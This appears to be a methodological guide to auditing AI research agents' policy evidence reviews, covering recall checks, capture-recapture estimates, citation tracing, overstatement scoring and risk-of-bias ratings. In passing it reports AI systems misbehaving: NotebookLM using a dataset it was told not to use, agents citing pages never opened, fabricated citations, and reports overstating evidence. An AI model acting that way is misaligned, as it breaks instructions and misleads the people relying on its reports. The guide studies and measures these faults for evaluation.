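1. Before the search, collect studies that meet the written criteria. Draw on several sources, such as earlier reviews and experts' recommendations, and avoid the databases that the search will use.
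2. Keep the list away from the agent.
3. Divide the number of these studies in the agent's records by the number on the list. The result is called relative recall.
4. Look at each missed study and work out why the agent missed it.

For a real question about wage subsidies, Youth Futures Foundation's *The impact of wage subsidies on youth employment* (2023) would be a natural source of known studies. It shouldn't be the only one, because an agent that finds the same report could copy its references and score well without searching widely. In the weather test, NotebookLM similarly used the human reviewers' public dataset despite an instruction not to, and Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded its search from the results.

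A short list of known studies gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If an agent finds 12 of 15 known studies, its relative recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. The results of the missed studies are often more informative than the percentage. If all three missed studies found no effect, the judge should worry more than if the agent had missed five studies whose results varied.

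Most human reviewers don't report testing their searches against known studies. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews and 100 Cochrane protocols from 2022, and only one in each group mentioned doing so. But collecting 15 such studies might take only an afternoon, and comparing them with the search results could reveal that the agent never got past a paywall.

The third check compares the documents the agent found, opened and cited. If the agent found a relevant study but never opened it, the log may show that the page was blocked, in which case an analyst with a library login can fetch the paper. If the agent opened a study but left it out of the report, the judge should read that study, because the agent could have omitted an unwelcome result. The agent will also have cited some documents it never opened, which is one cause of overstated claims.

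Finally, someone should search again independently. As with screening, a person (ideally a librarian) or a different agent is better than a second run of the same agent, which would hit the same paywalls. Even combined, the five tools in the weather test missed 45 of the 102 articles. Anyone who arranges a search through a library login should also check that the library's licence permits it, as Featherstone advises doing before adopting any AI search tool.

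### Estimating what both searches missed

A second search also gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. A 2024 comparison involving the UK government shows how this works and how it can go wrong. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity. Both had about two years' experience in the same kind of job and were given the same briefing, broad search terms and criteria. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with writing.

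The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the 117.75 hours for the human-only review. Most of the saving came from analysing the papers (15 hours against 34) and synthesising them (18.5 against 32.5). Revisions took longer with AI (27 hours against 18.25) because the officials who commissioned the reviews thought the human first draft was stronger.

The final reviews were of similar quality but had only 4 sources in common. Another 16 appeared only in the human-only review, and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. Even when the researchers typed the same question into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

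Each review identified six ways technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues judged four of the six to be thematically similar across the two reviews. The matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", for example, the human-only review concluded that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted one concluded that new technology can lower fixed costs, particularly for smaller firms. Those two claims could lead a minister to quite different policies.

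Egan's comparison had only one researcher in each arm, so it can't separate the effect of AI from ordinary differences between two people, and its tools date from early 2024. Broader pilots exist, such as the one on 19 UK development and diplomacy reports that Avis, Ball and colleagues describe in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (2026). Egan's comparison is useful here because it lists the sources each review used.

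Capture-recapture turns such an overlap into an estimate of the total. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied it to literature searches. If one search finds M studies, another finds n, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

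N = M × n ÷ m

For the two technology reviews, this gives 20 × 22 ÷ 4 = 110 eligible sources. The AI-assisted review included 4 of the 20 sources in the human-only one, or 20%. If it also included 20% of all eligible sources, its 22 sources are 20% of 110. The two reviews used 38 different sources between them, which would leave 72 that neither used.

The figure of 110 is very rough. One more shared source would have lowered it to 88, and one fewer would have raised it to 147. Spoor and colleagues recommend a different formula for small samples, (M + 1)(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which gives about 96. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 36 to 155, and its lower end is below the 38 sources already found.

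The calculation also assumes that the two searches were independent, meaning that finding a study in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. The researchers shared a briefing and search terms, and both would tend to find famous papers. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But their search engines favoured different papers, which would push the estimate up.

In the weather test, capture-recapture would have put the total at no more than about 67 articles, when the true number was 102. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common, which gives an estimate of at most 42 × 40 ÷ 25. Two agents that share a model and face the same paywalls can agree closely because they have missed the same articles.

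Both technology reviews were rapid reviews that sought the major research rather than all of it, and the human researcher cut a longlist of 77 studies to 20. If both researchers had found all 110 eligible sources and each had chosen about 20 at random, they would have shared only about four. A small overlap between two final reference lists may therefore reflect the researchers' different choices, even if both searches were excellent. To estimate what the searches missed, the judge should compare the full lists of records after applying the same criteria to both.

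The method works better when both searches are thorough. Spoor and colleagues compared a database search for trials in one diabetes journal with a page-by-page hand search. They estimated that 160 reports existed and that the two searches together had missed only two.

A rough estimate can still help the ministry decide whether to keep searching. Suppose the agent has found only Trials B and C, and a second search suggests that one more trial exists. To lift the simple average to the ministry's threshold of 5 points, the missing trial would have to show a gain of 10 points, since (3 + 2 + 10) ÷ 3 = 5. That is far larger than the gain in either known trial, so the ministry could reasonably stop looking and conclude that the subsidy probably falls short. If the two trials had averaged 5.5 points, a missing trial with a gain of less than 4 points would pull the average below the threshold, and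 another week of searching would be worth paying for.

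## Tracing each causal claim to its sources

Even if the agent found the right studies, its sentences may not follow from them. To check this, the judge lists every causal claim in the report and asks four questions about each source that the agent cited for it:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it about this?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Does it support the claim this strongly and this broadly?

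Asking the questions in this order saves time, because each one usually takes longer to answer than the one before, and a source that fails one needs no further checking.

### Finding the causal claims

Suppose the agent's report includes this invented passage:

> Wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment. They cut the cost of hiring, which drives small firms to take on inexperienced workers. Regions with subsidies have lower youth unemployment, so the ministry should extend the scheme.

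The opening sentence makes an obvious causal claim. The next makes another, about how subsidies work, which is easy to miss because it reads like background. The last sentence starts with an association, but its advice makes sense only if extending the scheme would lower unemployment. The judge should therefore list three causal claims.

The verb is the best clue to whether a sentence makes a causal claim. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which used a language model to classify the conclusions of research abstracts, treats "increase", "make", "lead to", "effective in" and "contribute to" as causal, along with any causal verb that follows "can". It treats "associated with", "linked with" and "predictor" as correlational. *Watch your language*, which examined 200 veterinary studies, also counts "affects", "influences", "reduces" and "impacts" as causal. Useful additions for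 policy reports are "drives", "boosts", "delivers" and "thanks to". Words like "may" and "could" make a claim less certain, but still causal.

Authors can avoid all these words and still imply causation. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, a review of papers in a general medical journal, notes that a take-home message implies causation whenever it encourages people to intervene. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* found that vaguer wording could make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. It used abstracts of two fictional studies, each in a causal version and a version that replaced words such as "causes" with "predicts". Both versions had the same study design and ended with the same policy conclusions.

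For each claim, the judge should copy the whole sentence and note the policy, the alternative, the outcome, the size of the effect, the place and date, and the references. The judge can also follow the instructions Lee and colleagues gave a model for extracting causal claims from economics papers, which were to exclude correlations, descriptive statistics, predictions and purely theoretical conjectures, and to spell out any shorthand. Their model ignored populations, places and dates at this stage, but a judge needs them, along with any hedges, for the fourth question. Singha Roy and colleagues told their extraction model that keeping only the assertive half of a hedged statement was "the worst possible error".

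A model can make the list, and the judge can search the report for causal verbs to find claims the model missed. Some claims will have no reference, especially explanations such as the one about small firms. The judge should mark these claims as unsupported until the agent supplies a source.

### How researchers word their own findings

Researchers often use causal wording in studies that may not justify it. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* reports causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment. Some of those claims may be justified, because the count covers only wording and some observational designs can support a causal conclusion.

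*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares wording with method more directly, but in research on how AI models work internally, a field far from policy. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as causally stronger than the method allowed. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

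Economics papers contain both well-tested and untested claims. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, used AI to map the claims in 44,852 papers. The share backed by a causal research design rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020, so most claims in recent papers still rest on other kinds of evidence. An agent could cite a paper on a careful trial of wage subsidies as evidence for a remark in it about small firms that the trial did not test.

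A causal claim can be overstated in the study itself or in the agent's report of it. If before-and-after study E states that the subsidy "raised employment by 11 points", an agent that repeats this has reported its source faithfully, and the error is in the study. If the study states only that employment "was 11 points higher after the subsidy began", an agent that writes "raised" has introduced the error. Tracing a claim to its source catches only the agent's error, so the judge also has to examine the study's design to catch errors in the study.

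### Does the source exist?

Suppose the agent cited four sources for the claim that "wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment": Trial B, before-and-after study E, a paper on apprenticeships, and an article in a well-known labour journal, "Hiring Credits and Young Workers". The judge should open each link, look up the title on the publisher's site, and check that the authors, journal and year match the reference. The journal has never published an article titled "Hiring Credits and Young Workers", and a wider search finds nothing, so the judge crosses out that reference.

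The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report about its health workforce. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist, some under the names of real researchers, and drew on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One researcher confirmed that a paper listing her as an author does not exist.

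Deloitte Canada said it was correcting a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. It said it had used AI to support some citations but not to write the report. The existence of false references is well established, but the claim that AI invented them is only an allegation.

Paoli also describes an earlier Australian case in which the use of AI is clearer. A researcher found that a $290,000 Deloitte report on the welfare system cited nonexistent papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The firm disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, and it had to refund part of the fee. Deloitte again said that the findings were unaffected.

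In the United States, missing studies came up in a lawsuit over federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services had begun requiring the programmes it funds to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. In August 2026, a federal judge granted only part of the plaintiffs' request but temporarily stopped the department from implementing its new policy (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

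Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the department's funding notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers swore that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three resembled real articles in different journals. The judge wrote that the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the department's claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

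The judge identified other problems besides the citations, and his ruling is preliminary. The count comes from one side's lawyer, and the suggestion that the department used AI is an inference from the type of error.

A claim with an invented reference may still be true, but that reference gives it no support. The judge should delete the reference and see whether the remaining sources are enough. The judge could check Deloitte's assurances in much the same way, for example by redoing the Canadian cost-effectiveness analyses without the made-up papers. An invented reference is also a good reason to check every other reference in the report, including those for less important claims.

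### Is it about this, and does it support the claim?

A real source can be about a different subject from the claim it is cited for. Crosscheck reports that the plaintiffs found the real articles that the department might have meant. One, which the department had cited on adolescents' sexual decisions, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. Another, which it had cited for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, reviewed family-planning methods based on tracking fertility.

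The quickest way to spot such a mismatch is to compare the source with the ministry's one-page question. The paper on apprenticeships covers the right age group and outcome but the wrong policy, so the judge crosses it out too, leaving only Trial B and study E.

To decide whether a source supports the claim, the judge needs to find the result itself, usually in a table, because the authors' conclusion can mislead. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* asked three commercial models to classify cancer trials as positive or negative from different parts of their abstracts. Some models correctly classified a trial as negative from its title and abstract but as positive from the conclusions alone. This difference may be a sign of spin, such as leaving out the main result or stressing an improvement in one subgroup.

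OpenAI's o1 made this mistake on ten trials. In two of them, the conclusions were clear about which group did better, but the model failed to identify which group had received the new treatment. An agent that works from search snippets could make either kind of mistake.

Study E has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the subsidy raised employment. Trial B does test the effect on employment, but its confidence interval includes zero, so it supports at most the claim that the subsidy "may raise" employment.

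A source can pass these checks without having influenced the conclusion, because the agent could have looked for it afterwards.

Checking every claim by hand is slow, and models have not been reliable enough to do it instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark (a standard test) built at RAND, a US research organisation. The systems tested had to judge how faithful each claim was to a policy report, using six categories of truthfulness instead of just true and false. The categories show differences in how systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

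The systems chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time. If the six categories were equally common, guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the systems had some ability. The figures don't measure how serious the errors were, and mistaking a reasonable inference for a direct statement does less harm than accepting an unsupported claim.

Abdurahaman and colleagues tested basic setups and recommended trying newer reasoning models, which may do better. They also suggested adding claims that draw on several documents. Most of an agent's main conclusions are claims of this kind, which are likely to be harder to check.

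Models have also struggled to judge political claims. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-label scale. The models did poorly at matching the ratings, even with reasoning and web search.

It makes sense to have the model find the exact passage that supposedly supports each claim and a person read it. If the model can't find such a passage, the judge should treat the claim as unsupported until someone has searched the source.

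### Does it support the claim this strongly and this broadly?

The agent's sentence now rests on Trial B alone. That trial's best estimate is 3 percentage points, below the 5-point threshold for "substantial" on the ministry's page. The trial tested one subsidy in one place, but the sentence covers wage subsidies in general. A sentence that fits the evidence would be: "In one trial, a wage subsidy raised youth employment by an estimated 3 percentage points, but the result was also consistent with no effect."

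Models often broaden findings when they summarise them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes, shown here with invented examples:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular people to a whole category | Among jobseekers in the trial, the subsidy was effective | Wage subsidies are effective |
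| From past to present tense | The subsidy raised employment | The subsidy raises employment |
| From a finding to advice | Subsidised jobseekers found work sooner | Ministries should subsidise jobseekers |

Generalisations like these appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts that the models summarised. With a simple request for a summary, they appeared in 40 of 100 summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41 by ChatGPT-4.5, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3 70B. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained these generalisations twice as often as the abstracts did, a difference that only narrowly missed significance.

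Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The rates differed by a smaller factor. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would have.

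The expert summaries, by contrast, did not differ significantly from the articles. Specialists wrote them for other specialists, which makes them a demanding human baseline, and university press officers might well have done worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how texts were worded and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so some of the generalisations they counted may have been reasonable. Readers may still interpret them differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that lay people, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". An economist might read "wage subsidies raise employment" as a statement about the average effect, while a minister might take it to mean that the next scheme will raise employment.

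### Measuring how far a report overstates its evidence

The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier, and each summary covered a single text. Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems on full research reports. They wanted to measure smoothing, the overstating of conclusions drawn from several sources. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models at every step:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and limits.
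2. Two more models search every document that the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports the conclusion. The other, a sceptic, looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Another model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the evidence addresses. For a wage subsidy, these might be the size of the effect, how long the jobs last and who benefits.
4. Each piece of evidence goes under the aspect it concerns, so that findings about lasting jobs appear next to other findings about lasting jobs.
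5. A judge model, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, and a 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means something important has to change, such as its scope or certainty, but its general direction stays the same. A 4 means the conclusion has to be narrowed substantially or changed to a mixed one, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. If the agent had cited all six wage-subsidy studies, "substantially raise" would probably deserve a 4, because the trials point to a small and uncertain gain.

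Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four datasets. The ranges in this table run from each system's lowest result on any dataset to its highest:

| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
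| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | Under 1% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Not visible |

Even in the best result on any dataset, more than a fifth of the conclusions needed an important change. Scores of 5 were rare for most systems, so the typical faulty conclusion was partly supported but exaggerated.

QUEST, an open research agent, opened the most pages, but its reports received some of the worst scores. Its reading tool sends each page to another model, which returns only an extract relevant to QUEST's stated goal, so QUEST may never see a warning elsewhere on the page. The page counts for the two Claude systems include only pages they fetched in full. These systems may have read more, because their search results also contain text, though outsiders can't see how much.

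### How far to trust the scores

To check the judge model, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that researcher gave only 62% a score of at least 3. The researcher therefore found more than a third of the conclusions GPT-5 flagged acceptable, or nearly so. A score of 3 is a reason to read the sources, but it isn't enough on its own to reject a claim.

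The choice of judge also makes a large difference. On the same 73 conclusions, these were the average scores for three systems:

| Scored by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the systems in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, far more than a quarter of Luna's conclusions would probably have scored 3 or more. Someone with enough human scores could estimate a judge model's errors and correct for them.

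Favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking, although GPT-5 is an OpenAI model and might favour OpenAI's own systems. GPT-5 gave Luna higher scores than the human scorer did and gave the other two lower ones, but the Gemini and Claude judges put an even bigger gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research than GPT-5 did.

SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents that the report cites. If the agent had cited only before-and-after studies D, E and F, which found gains of 9 to 11 points, "wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment" might have received a perfect score. A good score therefore means little unless the search was good and someone has checked the quality of the studies. The test questions were mostly about AI and computer science, so the percentages may differ for policy research.

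### What makes reports more careful

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns, which a reader can look for without any software:

- Unsupported composition, where the agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One study might find that subsidies increase hiring and another that coaching helps people keep jobs. A report that recommends both together as a route to lasting work has gone beyond either study.
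- Scope expansion, where the conditions of a result disappear. A gain among 18- to 24-year-olds in one city becomes a gain among "young people".
- Premature closure, where the wording settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Typical phrases are "definitively proves" and "the best approach".

The wording of a request can encourage these errors. Smoothing was more pronounced when the agent was asked to compare two options or give an overview of a topic. If a ministry asks whether subsidies or coaching work better, the question may lead the agent to pick one. It would be safer to ask what the studies found about each and whether any study compared them directly.

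Telling the agent to be accurate may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change this setting.

More specific instructions worked better for Singha Roy and colleagues. They told agents to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and say when the evidence did not support one. They also tried giving the agents the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited, with web search turned off. On 61 questions, the shares of conclusions scoring 3 or more were:

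| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone, probably because an agent can't report a limitation it has never seen. Conclusions often kept their central message but lost the conclusive language and included the missing conditions.

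The sceptic's findings are also useful for revising reports. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents the evidence SmoothScore had collected and asked them to revise their reports, scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revising without new material added only 0.4 and 1.1 points. However, the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals.

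The ministry can copy this without special software by uploading the full studies, giving the agent the specific instructions, and asking a different model to find evidence in the studies against each conclusion. A person should still check the conclusions the decision depends on, because between an eighth and a quarter of conclusions needed an important change even when the agent had the full documents and instructions.

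## Checking how the bias of each study was judged

A report can describe every source accurately and still be wrong, because the studies themselves may be biased. Reviewers rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct pushed its estimate away from the true effect. The judge has to check any such ratings in the agent's report. If there are none, someone has to rate at least the studies that the decision depends on.

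### Five designs and how they fail

Every study design uses a stand-in for what would have happened without the policy. To judge a study, it helps to identify that stand-in and what could make it a poor one.

A randomised trial of a subsidy compares people who won a lottery for it with people who lost. The lottery no longer makes the two groups comparable if officials steer keen applicants into the subsidy group, or if many people drop out and those who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

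A before-and-after study compares the same people or place at two dates, so an economic recovery between those dates can look like an effect of the policy. People also tend to join programmes when they are doing unusually badly, and many would have recovered without help.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that didn't. Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026), in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, give the example of Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage, which compared New Jersey after it raised its minimum with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. In an invented example, youth employment rises from 50% to 60% in a region with a wage subsidy and from 48% to 56% in a region without one:

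effect = (60 − 50) − (56 − 48) = 10 − 8 = 2 percentage points

The calculation assumes that both regions would have gained the same 8 points without the subsidy, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't test this directly, so they usually check whether the regions followed similar trends in earlier years. But a test that finds no significant difference in earlier trends may have had too little data to detect one, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*.

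Their checklist for these studies also covers anticipation, spillovers and other policies introduced at the same time. Employers who know that a subsidy starts in June may stop hiring in April, which lowers the "before" figure and exaggerates the gain. Subsidised workers may take jobs from people across the regional border, which lowers employment in the comparison region and also exaggerates the gain. If the subsidised region opened a training centre in the same month, the calculation would include the centre's effect in the subsidy's.

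Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off in the rules. If only people under 25 qualify for the subsidy, researchers compare people just below that age with people just above it, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike. That assumption fails if another benefit also ends at 25, or if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. This is hard to do with age, but applicants can under-report their income to qualify for a means-tested scheme. The result also applies mainly to people near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about 18-year-olds.

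An instrumental variable is something that changes who gets the policy and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the ministry writes to employers in randomly chosen towns about the subsidy. In those towns, the share of young jobseekers who get a subsidy is 20 percentage points higher than elsewhere, and the share in work is 1 point higher. If the letters raised employment only through the subsidy, the subsidy's estimated effect is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points, which just meets the ministry's threshold. But if the letters also advertised a free recruitment service, and that service produced half of the extra employment, the subsidy's effect is 0.5 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five.

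This estimate covers only the people whose subsidy depended on the letter, whom economists call compliers. The ministry wants to know about all eligible jobseekers, who may respond differently. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises research on compliers as an example of reluctance to face uncertainty in policy analysis.

Randomised trials are a small part of the research an agent will find. In a sample of economics papers by human authors, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that 24% used difference-in-differences as their main design, 17% used instrumental variables and 10% used randomised trials. Among AI-generated papers, 74% used difference-in-differences, so the design may become more common.

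### Rating a trial and a before-and-after study

RoB 2 is Cochrane's current tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials. Reviewers rate five domains as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" and then give an overall rating. They rate one outcome at a time, as Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*. The same trial could therefore be at low risk for employment measured from tax records and at high risk for self-reported job satisfaction.

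With invented details, an analyst's ratings of Trial B might look like this:

| RoB 2 domain | What the analyst finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer drew the names after everyone had applied, and the groups had similar ages and schooling | Low risk |
| Deviations from the intended policy | Everyone knew who had the subsidy, but jobcentres gave both groups their usual help, and the researchers kept everyone in their original group | Low risk |
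| Missing outcome data | Tax records cover 98% of each group | Low risk |
| Measurement of the outcome | The tax office records employment in the same way for both groups | Low risk |
| Selection of the reported result | The researchers had figures for 6, 9 and 12 months, published only the last, and had no written plan | Some concerns |

The overall rating can be "low risk" only if all five domains are, so Trial B gets "some concerns". Its wide confidence interval doesn't affect the rating, because an imprecise estimate isn't necessarily biased.

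The judge can easily check whether an agent has followed the rule for the overall rating. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) includes such a test, in which a model receives five domain ratings and must give the overall one.

ROBINS-I is the equivalent tool for studies without random assignment. Reviewers compare the study with a hypothetical trial of the same policy. *SGLT2 Inhibitors and the Risk of Infections in Type 2 Diabetes*, a medical review that used the tool, lists its seven domains as confounding, selection of participants, classification of who got the intervention, deviations from the intended intervention, missing data, measurement of outcomes, and selection of the reported result. The domain with the worst rating sets the overall rating.

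Another medical review, *Weight-Related Outcomes After Revisional Bariatric Surgery*, quotes the definitions of the ratings. "Low" means that the study is comparable to a well-run randomised trial, and "moderate" that it is sound for a study without randomisation. "Serious" means that it has important problems, and "critical" that it is too flawed to provide any useful evidence on the effect.

Study E, a before-and-after study, could do well in most of these domains. Suppose it used complete tax records, the law fixed the subsidy's start date, and the definition of employment never changed. But youth employment was rising across the whole country that year, and the study had no comparison group. An analyst could reasonably rate confounding as critical, which makes the overall rating critical too. A more lenient analyst might choose "serious".

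Policy reviewers often use the simpler Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which criminologists developed in the 1990s for evaluations of crime prevention. Scores run from 1 to 5 and depend mainly on the study's design. In a version that British reviewers use for local economic policy, a before-and-after comparison with no control group and no adjustment for other factors scores 1. Difference-in-differences can score up to 3, regression discontinuity and instrumental variables up to 4, and a randomised trial up to 5. The reviewers can lower the score if the researchers applied the design badly. Trial B would probably score 5 and study E would score 1.

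### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually test a model's ratings by comparing them with human ones. The percentage of matching ratings can mislead, because two people who both rate most studies as low-risk will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Suppose that a person and a model each rate 100 studies:

| | Model: high risk | Model: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
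| Person: high risk | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Person: low risk | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 studies, or 70%. If they had handed out the same numbers of high and low ratings at random, they would both have said "high" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of studies and both "low" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

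A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". When there are more than two possible ratings, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing "low risk" with "high risk" more than confusing "low risk" with "some concerns".

Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes. In the example, the model flagged 20 of the 30 studies that the person rated high-risk, a sensitivity of 67%. It gave the same rating as the person to 50 of the 70 low-risk studies, a specificity of 71%. Low sensitivity leads a ministry to trust bad studies, while low specificity wastes analysts' time or leads the ministry to discard good studies.

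Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the studies deserve the same rating. Suppose two raters call the same 90 of 100 studies low-risk, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten high-risk. They agree on 90% of the studies, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The judge should therefore ask for the full table of ratings, or at least both kappa and the percentage agreement.

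### How well models and people rate bias

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) used one randomised trial from each of 50 medical meta-analyses, which are reviews that combine results statistically. ChatGPT-o3 read each paper and rated the trial's risk of bias with RoB 2, as did a panel of three people. Neither saw the ratings published in the meta-analyses.

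The model's median kappa with the panel was 0.33 across the ratings, but only 0.23 for the overall verdict. It rated more trials as high-risk than the panel did (17 against 11), but identified only 5 of the panel's 11, which Gandhi and colleagues report as a sensitivity of 0.46. The panel had not given that rating to the other 12 trials that the model rated high-risk.

The reviewers who wrote the meta-analyses also caught only 5 of those 11 trials, but they flagged just one other trial as high-risk, so their specificity was 0.97, against 0.69 for the model. The model was no worse than the reviewers at spotting the trials that worried the panel, but it raised many more false alarms.

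The prompt probably explains some of the strictness, because it told the model to rely only on what the paper reported, while the panel looked up trial registries. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, by Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), four models also failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers. But using the human ratings for the domain that depended on protocols hardly improved overall agreement, so missing protocols can't be the whole explanation. Uploading the protocol with the paper is still sensible.

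On 100 trials rated with RoB 2, the four models' kappas with published human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports a weighted kappa of 0.51 between the older ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors. This difference doesn't mean that models got worse, because the studies used different trials, prompts and human raters, and only one used weighted kappa. Sensitivities for high-risk trials were closer, at 53% for ChatGPT-4o and 46% and 55% in the two tests of ChatGPT-o3. A ministry that relied on either model to find high-risk trials could expect to miss about half of them.

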